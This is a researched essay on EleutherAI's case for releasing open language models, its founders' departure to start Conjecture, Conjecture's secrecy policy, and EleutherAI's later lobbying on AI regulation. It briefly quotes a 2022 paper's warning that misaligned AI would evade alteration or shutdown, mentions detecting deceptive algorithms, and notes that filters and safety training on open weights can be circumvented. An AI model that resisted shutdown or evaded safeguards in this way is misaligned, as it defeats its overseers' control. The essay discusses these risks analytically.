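# EleutherAI's public case for open AI models before and after the Conjecture split

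## What was EleutherAI, and why did its founders release large language models?

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that trains and studies large language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and can then produce it, and releases the results for free. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, a chat platform. According to EleutherAI's website, its founders were Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao. In 2022 Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment. Stella Biderman, the lead scientist on EleutherAI's largest early model, came to run EleutherAI after they left. Judging whether EleutherAI's reasons for openness changed after that requires knowing what they were before, and the founders left a fairly full account of them.

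EleutherAI's founders were responding to GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper at the end of May 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that OpenAI kept the model and its training data to itself, sold access through an API (a connection over which customers send text and receive the model's reply) and gave Microsoft an exclusive license. Outsiders could use GPT-3 but could not examine its weights. A model has open weights when anyone may download, run and modify its trained parameters. Open-source AI usually also requires releasing the code and either the training data or a full account of it, although people still argue over the exact definition. EleutherAI aimed for this fuller kind of release from the beginning.

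Leahy told VentureBeat that the group started as "something of a joke", when he suggested on another Discord server that someone should replicate GPT-3. He had earlier tried to replicate its predecessor, GPT-2, but kept his version private after safety researchers persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent. This time he had collaborators and free use of Google's specialized chips through a research program. The members first called their new server LibreAI, but soon renamed it EleutherAI, after the ancient Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI (2021) wrote in an account of its first year that they "didn't actually expect to get very far".

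They began with data because OpenAI had not released its own. On January 1, 2021, *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) presented 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code and books. EleutherAI released two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on March 21 and GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion, in June. Meanwhile, CoreWeave, a cloud company, had offered its hardware in exchange for a larger model, an open GPT-3 equivalent that its customers could use. A global chip shortage slowed that work, and EleutherAI (2022) did not publicly release the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, until February 9, 2022. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) count each of these models as the largest publicly available English model of its type when it was released, excluding an 11-billion-parameter model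 that performed worse than much smaller ones.

### The 2021 argument for release

People concerned about AI risk objected to such releases often enough that EleutherAI published a response, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), which InfoQ (2021) attributed to Leahy. The post described AI safety as one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important. EleutherAI's members were thinking about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and about existential risk (x-risk). Here, x-risk is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future, outcomes far worse than spam.

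EleutherAI's founders argued that safety researchers needed access to the weights of large models. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, usually requires the weights, which an API does not supply. Some abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples, only become noticeable in large models. The group also took very seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, would be little more than a scaled-up transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses. In that case, researchers could learn something about the dangerous models to come from experiments on the models of 2021. Otherwise, releasing a model would do much less for safety.

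EleutherAI also had to show that the models it wanted to release were not themselves the danger. It argued that GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over, so models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous", and researchers had time to study such models before they became truly dangerous. This reasoning seems sound about whether a model of GPT-3's size might seize control by itself. It is weaker about what people might do with one, because OpenAI had kept GPT-3 behind an API, where it could cut off a customer who abused it.

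EleutherAI argued in the post that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build. After that, anyone with enough money could build one, and the post lists six projects that were doing so, including Megatron-LM in the United States and PanGu-α in China. The group gave no calculation for the 99%, which is probably best read as emphasis. The figure matters less than the argument, which is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

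EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and it thought that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile because well-funded ones could not be stopped. This argument holds only if the most dangerous actors are also well funded. A malicious group that can't afford to train a model gains a great deal from a free download, and the post doesn't address that case separately.

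The last premise is that secrecy is not security. The worry here was about propaganda and the public's ability to tell true from false. EleutherAI compared language models to "Photoshop for text" and said that society had coped with Photoshop without banning it. It dismissed putting models behind a paid API as security theatre, since troll farms and recommendation algorithms did more harm at less cost. Whether or not this is right about disinformation, it has little bearing on existential risk, because nobody would argue that society should get used to a model that could end the world.

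The post says EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the post gives no threshold between the two. This promise did not constrain the volunteers, who had no prospect of building such a model. But it does show that the founders were defending the release of models of a size that someone else had already built and run without disaster, and that they would have wanted a new argument for releasing anything larger.

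### The alignment case in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper

*GPT-NeoX-20B*, the February 2022 technical report on the last of the early models, gave a fuller statement. Black, Biderman and colleagues wrote that transformative AI (TAI) was approaching and would cause catastrophic damage if its values did not match human ones. They wrote that misaligned systems at or above human intelligence would evade alteration or shutdown, "posing a significant existential risk to humanity". They thought there was a significant chance that developers would build TAI mainly with existing techniques, so they wanted more people to work on alignment under that assumption, which researchers call prosaic alignment.

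Limited access to the latest models hindered alignment research. Only large organizations had these models, and far fewer people there worked on alignment than on capabilities (making models able to do more). Black and colleagues pointed out that interpretability researchers must inspect and change a model's weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it runs), and that many methods for controlling a model require training it further. The group also released copies of the model saved every thousand training steps so that others could study how it had developed.

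The report lists five research directions. Mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the computations inside a model, might catch deceptive algorithms before they cause harm. A model that has learned to predict human writing may also have a usable representation of human values, which developers could use to reward other systems for good behavior. The other three ideas were to have models write out their reasoning in plain language, to have them simulate goal-seeking characters and see whether these avoid the failures expected of pure goal-maximizers, and to use models as assistants in alignment research. The case for open weights is strongest for interpretability. The report acknowledges that some alignment research needs only API access, which is enough to ask a model to write out its reasoning, for example.

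Black, Biderman and colleagues released a revised version of *GPT-NeoX-20B* in April 2022. It named "ethics and alignment researchers" as the intended users and explained why people who study the present harms of AI need access to models. It kept the five research directions but dropped the warnings about approaching transformative AI and existential risk. *GPT-NeoX-20B* now also criticised the idea that governments and companies should have such models while others should not, since governments and companies were "overwhelmingly more likely to do large scale harm" than a random individual. Leahy and Black, Conjecture's founders, signed both versions, so the paper had already moved away from the language of existential risk with their names on it. The revised version credits its alignment material to Gao, Leahy, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell. It went to an academic workshop, and the new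 audience may explain the revisions better than a change of mind.

### Was secrecy futile?

Events since 2020 allow a rough test of the claim that keeping models secret achieves nothing. In the 2021 post EleutherAI cited an estimate by OpenAI that its lead over replications was about six months at best. Six months from the GPT-3 paper runs to the end of November 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies by the researcher Ben Cottier, dates the first successful explicit replication, Meta's OPT-175B, to May 2022. Set beside EleutherAI's own models, the sequence looks like this:

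| Open model | Release | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Share of GPT-3's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 10 | 2.7 billion | 1.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 12 | 6 billion | 3.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 | 20 billion | 11% |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | 175 billion | 100% |

On this count the public waited almost four times as long as the estimate implied. But EleutherAI's claim was about well-funded actors, and for them six months was about right. Rethink Priorities reports that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had produced a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, after seven months. The problem is the post's next claim, that if volunteers with donated computers can put together such a model, "just about anyone can". The volunteers never put one together, and their largest model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

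Cottier also estimated how much OpenAI's secrecy contributed to the delay. He thought GPT-NeoX-20B would have come out two months sooner (90% confidence interval: one to six months) and OPT-175B two weeks sooner (one to six weeks) if OpenAI had published its training code. He estimated that a lack of large enough datasets and of code to process raw text delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks (one to ten weeks). OpenAI did publish GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. Black and colleagues at EleutherAI used the batch size of the largest GPT-3 model and chose a learning rate between those of two GPT-3 models. Cottier guessed that this saved the project two weeks (zero to six weeks). He also estimated that knowing the settings would save anyone who copied GPT-3 about 8% of the computing cost (1% to 20%), or $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million).

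These are one researcher's best guesses, and he says he is highly uncertain about them. Even at the top of both intervals, missing code and data account for about eight of the 20 months that GPT-NeoX-20B took. The rest presumably went on scarce chips, a lack of experience, and most contributors working in their spare time. This partly supports EleutherAI. The GPT-3 paper revealed a great deal, more than just that such a model was possible. But "futile" is too strong. OpenAI withheld the weights, and for nearly two years the public had no open model as good as GPT-3, which has some value to anyone who thinks alignment research needs time.

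### The objection about acceleration

The more serious objection is about time. If safety depends on finishing alignment research before dangerous AI arrives, open models help both, because people can download them to make them safer or to learn how to build stronger ones. The founders never denied this. Gao and colleagues wrote in the Pile paper that they "accept the reality that the Pile could potentially accelerate AI timelines". They replied that halting technology is extremely difficult, if not impossible, and that the alignment problem can be solved only through development, testing and "(hopefully non-existential) failure". This defense is weak because speeding up AI development could still do harm, even though stopping it may well be impossible.

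By February 2022, Black and colleagues had a better reply. They argued that work which advances alignment more than capabilities should reduce existential risk on balance. They said their release met this test because the laboratories pushing hardest on capabilities would gain little from a model that "significantly trails the state of the art", and because the most valuable knowledge, that scaling up language models works, was already public.

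The comparison with the frontier is accurate. Other developers had by then built models of up to 530 billion parameters, and in EleutherAI's published scores, GPT-NeoX-20B averaged 49.3% on standard language tasks, against 54.0% for the largest GPT-3, which was almost two years old. Cottier likewise judged that open weights had probably not sped up the development of more advanced models much in the cases he studied, but he expected them to speed up progress on particular applications. For OPT-175B and BLOOM, another open model, he estimated a speedup of about half a month, with a range of zero to two months.

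The reply is less convincing for data than for weights. Black and colleagues mention that the developers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model larger than any EleutherAI released, had confirmed training it on the Pile. Meta also used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B. The argument for release also relies on the model being far from the cutting edge, yet the same February report says that many research questions require models "as close to the cutting edge as possible". Alignment researchers can learn more from an open model that is closer to the frontier, but it is also harder to assume that capabilities researchers will learn nothing from it.

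The authors seem to have seen this. They wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and urged every developer to think carefully about what to release, how and when. Leahy and Black soon faced the question again at Conjecture, which adopted a policy of keeping risky results private.

### Motives other than safety

In a July 2021 history of the group, EleutherAI wrote that safety research "was always a primary motivation". It also cited boredom during the pandemic, the fun of trying and irritation at how little OpenAI said about its data. EleutherAI presented its distrust of companies as a safety argument, writing that for-profit firms "have explicit incentives to downplay risks and discourage security probing" and that outsiders should therefore be able to check their technology.

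The founders also wanted access for its own sake. Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that the group could have the most influence by letting "low-resource users, especially academics" study these models, and then mentioned the group's own safety research. Phang and colleagues recall that the early members wanted a model like GPT-3 to be available for public use, study and scrutiny, partly so that its dangers would not stay hidden from the public. In a later statement to the US Senate, Biderman said the founders felt that withholding GPT-3 had stifled innovation and research.

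Most of these accounts are retrospective, and each may be slanted toward what its audience wanted to hear. The Pile paper and the VentureBeat interview date from the group's first year, before the split. The paper discusses misaligned AI and morally catastrophic outcomes, while in the interview Leahy talks mostly about academics and industry labs. Leahy co-authored the paper, which appeared within weeks of the interview.

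## Why did Connor Leahy and Sid Black leave, and how did each side describe it?

Connor Leahy and Sid Black wanted to pay people to work on alignment full time and to be able to keep some of the results private. EleutherAI's new leaders agreed with them about pay but kept the research public. Leahy explained this difference when he announced Conjecture in April 2022.

### How the split unfolded

Leahy had probably been working toward Conjecture for several months when he signed the February 2022 paper defending the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's largest early model. In a July 2022 interview, he said that he had the idea for a company very early in EleutherAI's life but shelved it, and that it became concrete around September or October 2021. Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the software company GitHub, had offered to help EleutherAI and later donated money. When they met for coffee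 in Germany, Friedman asked Leahy whether he had ever thought of starting a company.

EleutherAI dates Conjecture's official launch to March 2022, when the company had five employees and three founders, the third being Gabriel Alfour, in a small rented office. Its investors included Friedman, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed later that year. Conjecture (2022) announced the company on April 8, six days before the revised GPT-NeoX-20B paper came out.

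EleutherAI later called the months from April to July 2022 its "identity crisis". Its members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. Former leaders had taken jobs elsewhere, and the remaining members worked mostly on projects that other organizations ran. Each departure encouraged more, because people wanted to be where the activity was. Leo Gao, EleutherAI's third founder, joined OpenAI to continue his alignment research, though he kept taking part in alignment discussions on the Discord server. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members who knew how to generate images from text. Louis Castricato left to start CarperAI, a lab that trained models on human preferences.

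Conjecture was therefore one of several places that drew people away, but one of the two that mattered most for alignment research. EleutherAI wrote that the departures to Conjecture and OpenAI had left it in no good position to do alignment research "outside of interpretability". That could give an organization reason to talk less about the wider alignment problem even if nobody had changed their mind.

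Stella Biderman spent the summer planning a reorganization and began it in August. Leahy and Black formally gave up their roles in early 2023, when EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute.

### Conjecture's account in 2022

In the comments on Leahy's *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (2022), a reader asked whether the company's "non-disclosure-by-default" publication policy was a change of mind from EleutherAI's position.

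Leahy replied that it was "a bit of change", but a smaller one than it looked, because EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything. He said the two organizations were separate and EleutherAI was "unaffected and will continue working open source". Conjecture would not publish its models by default, but it might release some case by case after asking alignment researchers outside the company.

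Leahy's main concern was infohazards, true information that could cause harm if it spread, such as a result that speeds up dangerous AI. EleutherAI had run into difficulties with these. Leahy thought its members had done "an astoundingly good job" of not publicizing every discovery, but that a community working in public can only contain so much, and nobody can take information back once it has spread. He also thought it "almost guaranteed" that serious alignment work on existing kinds of model would turn up ways to make them more capable. He argued that such models are limited partly because they don't reliably do what people want, so fixing this also makes them more powerful.

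This argument is awkward for EleutherAI because it also applies to alignment research done in public. If alignment and capabilities often advance together, it is much harder to tell which releases pass the GPT-NeoX-20B paper's test of helping alignment more than capabilities.

Even so, Leahy defended the earlier releases in a question session that same month, repeating the 2021 argument that the danger came from knowing such models were possible. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because if that knowledge causes most of the harm, a laboratory should guard new ideas more closely than the weights of a model weaker than those other laboratories already have.

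The same reasoning explains less well why Conjecture would also withhold models by default. Conjecture may have had a commercial reason, since it was a for-profit company and one product it was considering was an API "with useful models". Leahy didn't give that reason, however.

Leahy is right that EleutherAI never favored releasing everything. But by April 2022 he was saying that EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art, a much stricter limit than the 2021 post's example of a quadrillion parameters suggests.

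He went further in the July interview and said EleutherAI had discovered at least two advances in capabilities before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The group later published on it. If he remembered correctly, EleutherAI was already keeping some work secret while it defended openness, but it had no written rules for doing so.

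Leahy also said in July that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, but he didn't think it was, and he pointed to interpretability researchers who had used the model. In *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast from the Open Source Initiative, he said that some "downstream effects of EleutherAI" might not have been a good idea. He compared the language models of the day to electricity, which people had been right not to ban, and thought that optimists about them had "somewhat of an upper hand". He called nuclear weapons "a whole different class of thing", and he expected that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous AI system that should not be released. He strongly disagreed with groups close to EleutherAI that wanted everything public.

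Leahy also wanted to move quickly. Conjecture was planning for the possibility that extremely powerful AI would arrive within five years, and he said that even a 30% chance of this was enough to act on.

### How the infohazard policy worked

On July 29, 2022, Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. The policy covered information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. This included code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. It also included the fact that Conjecture was using, or was interested in, a published method for faster training, because revealing this would draw attention to the method.

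Conjecture also kept secrets from its own staff, and justified this by calculating how likely a shared secret was to leak. If 30 people know all the company's secrets and each has a 99% chance of keeping them, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another, but the conclusion that a secret known to a whole company will probably get out doesn't depend much on that.

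The policy worked as follows:

1. Before a project began, its leader met the company's infohazard coordinator, who was Leahy. They established what the project covered, what already existed in writing, who knew about it and who needed to know.
2. They classed it as secret, private or public. Only listed individuals could know about a secret project, while a private project was open to certain groups, such as Conjecture and one other laboratory. Any new technical or conceptual project that might conceivably advance capabilities started as secret. Anyone could ask for secrecy, and Leahy had to justify a refusal.
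3. The team on a secret or private project kept a document listing who had access and which facts they could share more widely. By default they discussed the project aloud and put as little as possible in writing.
4. To let someone new into a secret, a member first consulted the project leader and then gave the other members a chance to object. Leahy settled any disagreement, and he could veto a newcomer whom everyone else accepted.
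5. Every member and the coordinator had to agree before a secret project became private. To make a private project public, the members had to agree unanimously and also win a strong majority among trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known alignment researchers, for this role.
6. Anyone who leaked on purpose lost their job immediately, senior leaders included. Leahy judged whether a leak was deliberate, or Alfour did if Leahy was the suspect. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes.

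Conjecture deliberately made it easier to close a project than to open one under these rules. The rules also gave Leahy a lot of power, since he knew every secret, decided disputes over access and judged suspected leaks. Conjecture said it published the policy partly so that others could hold it to account, but outsiders could check little beyond the fact that the rules existed, and not much about how the company applied them.

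Conjecture's policy required its staff to treat the public channels of EleutherAI's Discord server like any public internet forum. EleutherAI did its research in those channels, so nobody could follow the policy and do sensitive work in EleutherAI's usual way. Conjecture also said that the need for a coordinated organization was a major reason for starting a company "rather than just supplying EleutherAI with more compute". Gao was among the people who commented on the policy before publication.

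### EleutherAI's account

EleutherAI published a short retrospective in early 2023, which included Leahy's farewell, and a longer one soon afterwards. Leahy wrote that the alignment problem was "still far from being solved", that he was "needed elsewhere", and that he and Black were leaving EleutherAI in the hands of "my trusted friends". The farewell contained no complaint about open models, and he promised to stay around for advice.

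In the longer retrospective, EleutherAI attributed the departure mainly to the limits of unpaid labor. It said that volunteers who work for fun will not do boring jobs, and that large, difficult problems involve many such jobs. It mentioned infohazards only in a joke that Leahy could now legally force his employees to decorate the walls with geese and to keep infohazards to themselves.

The same passage compares running EleutherAI to herding brilliant cats with attention deficit disorder, a comparison Leahy had made almost word for word in his July 2022 interview. He may have helped write the passage, or the other authors may have borrowed his explanation. Either way, the passage is weak evidence that EleutherAI independently saw the split as he did.

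The retrospective's account of Biderman is better evidence. She had turned down offers from language-model companies because she thought it would be wrong to stop working on open-source AI, so she had no obvious reason to repeat Leahy's case for leaving. Yet EleutherAI wrote that she "eventually reached the same conclusion that Connor did": the group was too chaotic, and it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, then asking them to work for free.

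Leahy thought that working in public made secrets hard to keep, but Biderman thought it was why people came to EleutherAI at all, since anyone on its server could watch AI researchers at work and talk to them. Her solution was therefore to move research back onto the server. She opened a channel for Pythia, a set of models for studying how language models learn, persuaded two other researchers to run their projects in public, and helped contributors find money to work for EleutherAI part time.

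Nora Belrose, who had taken over one of EleutherAI's interpretability projects and later became its head of interpretability, came closest to criticizing Conjecture's approach. In a comment for the longer retrospective, she wrote that "too many alignment-minded folks" considered open models and open publication bad for the world because they either bring AGI closer or put advances into the wrong hands. She understood this view but disagreed with it "pretty strongly", and she called EleutherAI by far the most transparent organization working on interpretability and alignment. Belrose named nobody, and many alignment researchers outside Conjecture held this view, but it also fairly described Conjecture's reasons for secrecy.

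Leahy and Biderman disagreed about how alignment researchers should work, and each built an organization based on their own view, but they don't seem to have argued directly in public, then or later.

### The new institute and its money

Biderman became executive director and head of research, with Curtis Huebner as head of alignment and Shivanshu Purohit as head of engineering. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed the early funders as Stability AI, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, who was also backing Conjecture. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that forming a non-profit had allowed EleutherAI to take money from companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI.

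EleutherAI said that more than twenty of its regular contributors were now doing research full time. It promised not to restrict access to the server or hide its research from the public. It also named Leahy to its board of directors, alongside Colin Raffel, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. EleutherAI is unlikely to have appointed Leahy if the parting had been bitter, or if it had thought Conjecture's secrecy disqualified him from helping to oversee an open institute.

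Leahy was no longer on the board by the end of 2024. That year's tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, lists three voting members, Biderman, Raffel and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque. EleutherAI does not seem to have explained the change, so Leahy may have resigned or never taken up the seat. In December 2026 none of the three founders appeared on EleutherAI's *Staff* page, which does not list a board.

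The filing also suggests how far the institute had moved from volunteer work. The institute took in $2.8 million in 2024, up from just under $2 million in 2023, and spent about $2.6 million, three quarters of it on pay and benefits. Biderman earned $200,000. Large donors, unnamed in the public filing, gave at least 87% of the donations over the two years. By February 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, the backers also included Omidyar Network and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of work on catastrophic AI risk.

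Salaries did not fully solve the problem Leahy and Biderman had both identified. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were hiring her staff away at three or four times their pay.

### What Leahy and Black did later

Leahy soon became better known for trying to stop advanced AI development than for releasing models. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. EleutherAI's models were far weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would not have affected them. In May he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year he worked with ControlAI, a campaign group, to press governments for a pause on AGI. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and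 that he was joining ControlAI as its US director.

By August 2026 he wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In an interview for Ashby's *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (2026), he compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons but called it "an adversary" rather than a weapon or a tool, and said it would destroy whichever country built it. Such a ban would prevent developers from building the system whether or not they meant to publish its weights.

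Leahy was still defending the releases of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, though with some doubts, and his statements from that year don't support the idea that he left EleutherAI because he had turned against open models. He already distinguished the language models of the time from a future system that would be too dangerous to release. His later campaigns are about that more dangerous kind of system. They show that he became far more alarmed, or at least far more public about it, but they don't show whether he now thinks the releases of 2021 and 2022 were wrong.

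Black left a much smaller public record than Leahy. In April 2022 Leahy wrote that he and Black were still helping EleutherAI moderate its server and choose projects, but that Black, who had led the technical work on its larger models, had much less time for it. Three months later Black was third in line, after Leahy and Alfour, to take charge of Conjecture's secrets. Leahy announced both departures in his farewell in early 2023. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper is therefore the main evidence of Black's own views on openness.

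## What did EleutherAI tell lawmakers and the public under Stella Biderman?

EleutherAI urged governments not to make open research impossible, while Leahy was urging them to pause AI development. Between July 2023 and August 2024, it responded to a European law, a US Senate forum, an academic ranking, a federal consultation and a California bill. Biderman and her colleagues mainly argued that openness allows research, outside scrutiny and competition. They still talked about safety but said little about AI escaping human control.

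### The EU AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, which included new duties for developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks). EleutherAI responded in July with a blog post and a joint position paper. It welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency and documentation, and the requirement to assess whether training data are suitable. It complained that the draft did not distinguish between a hobbyist, a non-profit research group and OpenAI.

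EleutherAI used Pythia, the set of models it had released in April, as its example. Pythia had eight sizes of model, each trained on two datasets, and EleutherAI had published 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each of the resulting models. EleutherAI read the draft as counting each checkpoint as a separate model, so it would have had to document, test and report on more than 5,000 models as if each were a commercial product. Sixteen models with 154 checkpoints each come to 2,464, so the 5,000 figure presumably includes other variants. EleutherAI, a small institute, said it could not do such a project again under the draft. It also could not report all the energy data the Parliament wanted, because it rented its computers and the cloud companies treated some of that information as proprietary.

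*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, EleutherAI's joint paper with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future, gives the reasons more fully. It argues that open research makes AI safer and more accountable because more people can examine it, and that it lets small developers compete. It gives the example of Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into glamorous portraits and produced sexualized images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, and because LAION had published that model's training data, a reporter could search the data and find images that encouraged the behavior. This is a good argument for open data, since the weights alone would not have allowed that search. However, the harm in this example is bias, which is very different from the catastrophes that worried the founders.

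The signatories objected most to Article 28b, which set out duties for foundation models. It required a quality management system, which they said assumes a finished product and staff who know the law. The article might also require developers to hire independent auditors. Developers would have to keep documentation for ten years, and the signatories asked who would do this for a volunteer project. EleutherAI itself had operated for nearly three years without being a legal entity.

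They wanted the EU to confirm that publishing AI components in a public repository doesn't trigger the Act's duties, and to let researchers test systems in real-world conditions. But they did not ask for a complete exemption, and accepted that every foundation model put into service or on the market should meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. Commercial models, and models above a threshold set by the EU's new AI Office, would have further duties. In 2021 EleutherAI had named no threshold below its extreme example of a quadrillion parameters. Now it was willing to let a regulator decide which models deserved more scrutiny, although that scrutiny would not necessarily prevent their release.

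EleutherAI also promised to publish all its spending on complying with the final law, so that lawmakers elsewhere could learn from it. In May 2026, the policy section of its blog still had only two posts, the one containing this promise and a critique from October 2023.

### The Senate forum and the transparency index

Later in 2023 Biderman submitted a statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer organized to inform the US Senate about AI. She told the senators that independent researchers had founded the group because withholding GPT-3 "stifled innovation and specifically research on the capabilities, limitations, and biases" of the technology. This is true, but she did not mention that the founders were also concerned about transformative AI and had released models partly to help prevent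 a catastrophe.

Biderman wanted the government to fund computing through the Department of Energy and a proposed national research resource. She said that only the smallest of the five largest publicly released language models came from the United States. She also wanted legal clarity on copyright and AI training, which she called the one thing the forum should take away. She said that every month she spoke to another organization that would like to be more open about its work but felt the law was too unclear.

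Biderman also described Minerva, a mathematics model that Google had developed in 2022 and never let mathematicians use. EleutherAI had set out to reproduce it with several academics and had just released its first models for mathematics. So the institute was still rebuilding a model that a company had kept to itself, as the volunteers had done with GPT-3, but Biderman justified the work by the mathematics people could do with the model.

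Biderman still called safety "a real and pressing issue," but argued that filters and commercial APIs do not solve it, because users get around the filters easily and the filters often cover up deeper problems. The founders had made much the same complaint when they called API access security theatre. Biderman's examples, however, were social bias, unreliable models and tools that falsely claim to detect AI-written text. She also mentioned EleutherAI's research on measuring models' internal beliefs and controlling their behavior, which alignment researchers would recognize as their subject, though she didn't use the word "alignment."

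That October, EleutherAI also criticized an academic attempt to measure openness. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the index's first edition had assessed ten major developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labor. In a post by Biderman, her colleague Aviya Skowron and two co-authors, EleutherAI argued that the index instead measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Releasing both the weights and the training data earned only three of the 100 points. GPT-4 scored 48%, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model.

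The post acknowledged that its writers had a stake in this. Each had either worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model they thought the index had marked unfairly, or belonged to an institution involved in it. Their argument about the three points holds regardless.

They wrote that transparency is a tool for reaching other goals, such as accountability, much as EleutherAI had argued in 2021 that openness was a tool for safety research. They also objected to awarding transparency points for writing about possible future harms, and compared this to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. In the same passage they called AI safety research "an extremely valuable field of study in and of itself", though the comparison might look dismissive of AI risk out of context.

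### NTIA and the argument about marginal risk

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, invited public comments on whether the government should restrict open weights, for a report President Biden had ordered. The deadline was March 27, and the agency received 362 comments. EleutherAI filed one and joined nearly 50 organizations and researchers in signing the *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), which Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology had drafted.

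According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI warned that restricting open weights would be a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit. It argued that people close to where a model is used should control what it can do and how others may use it. They should also be able to study its internal behavior and search its training data for signs that it is unsafe for a particular purpose. A hospital or benefits office could run an open model on its own machines, without sending private records to a company.

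This is an argument about marginal risk, like the founders' claim that most of the damage from GPT-3 was already done. Stanford HAI (2024), in a comment with Princeton researchers, asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. For malware, the regulator would ask how much someone who wants to write it could already do with existing tools, how much more an open model would let them do, and whether preventing that is worth the loss to everyone else.

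The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on catastrophic risk from AI, told NTIA that nobody should release a model's weights without being confident that this will not cause significant harm. In its summary of the filing, *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI said that the AI systems of the time were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it added that there was no reliable way to predict a model's abilities before training it or to rule out unexpected ones afterwards, and that nobody could take back a release.

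Developers also can't guarantee that safeguards on open models will last. Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that anyone who downloads the weights of a model trained not to hack can retrain it to hack. Biderman was right that users often get round the filters on closed models too, so the difference is smaller than companies suggest. But a company that finds its filter has failed can repair it, suspend the user or withdraw the model, none of which it can do to a copy on someone else's computer.

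Marginal risk is worth measuring, but it is harder to use when a release is irreversible. Suppose a regulator's best guess is that an open model and a closed one are equally dangerous. If that guess is too low, the company can correct the mistake with the closed model but not the open one, so uncertainty is a reason for more caution about the open model. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten releases each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with the release before, together they add a full point.

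However, MIRI's rule would prevent a lot of useful research if regulators applied it strictly, because nobody can be entirely confident about any capable model. The two organizations disagreed little about the models EleutherAI had actually released, since MIRI did not think current systems were catastrophic. EleutherAI's founders had accepted something like MIRI's reasoning when they ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size. The Open Source Initiative's summary mentions no such limit in EleutherAI's comment to NTIA.

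### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was a bill about catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener wanted developers of the most expensive models to give "reasonable assurance" that they would not cause or enable "critical harms", such as an attack that kills large numbers of people. On August 8, 2024, EleutherAI, Mozilla and Hugging Face wrote to him that the bill needed significant changes (Mozilla, 2024).

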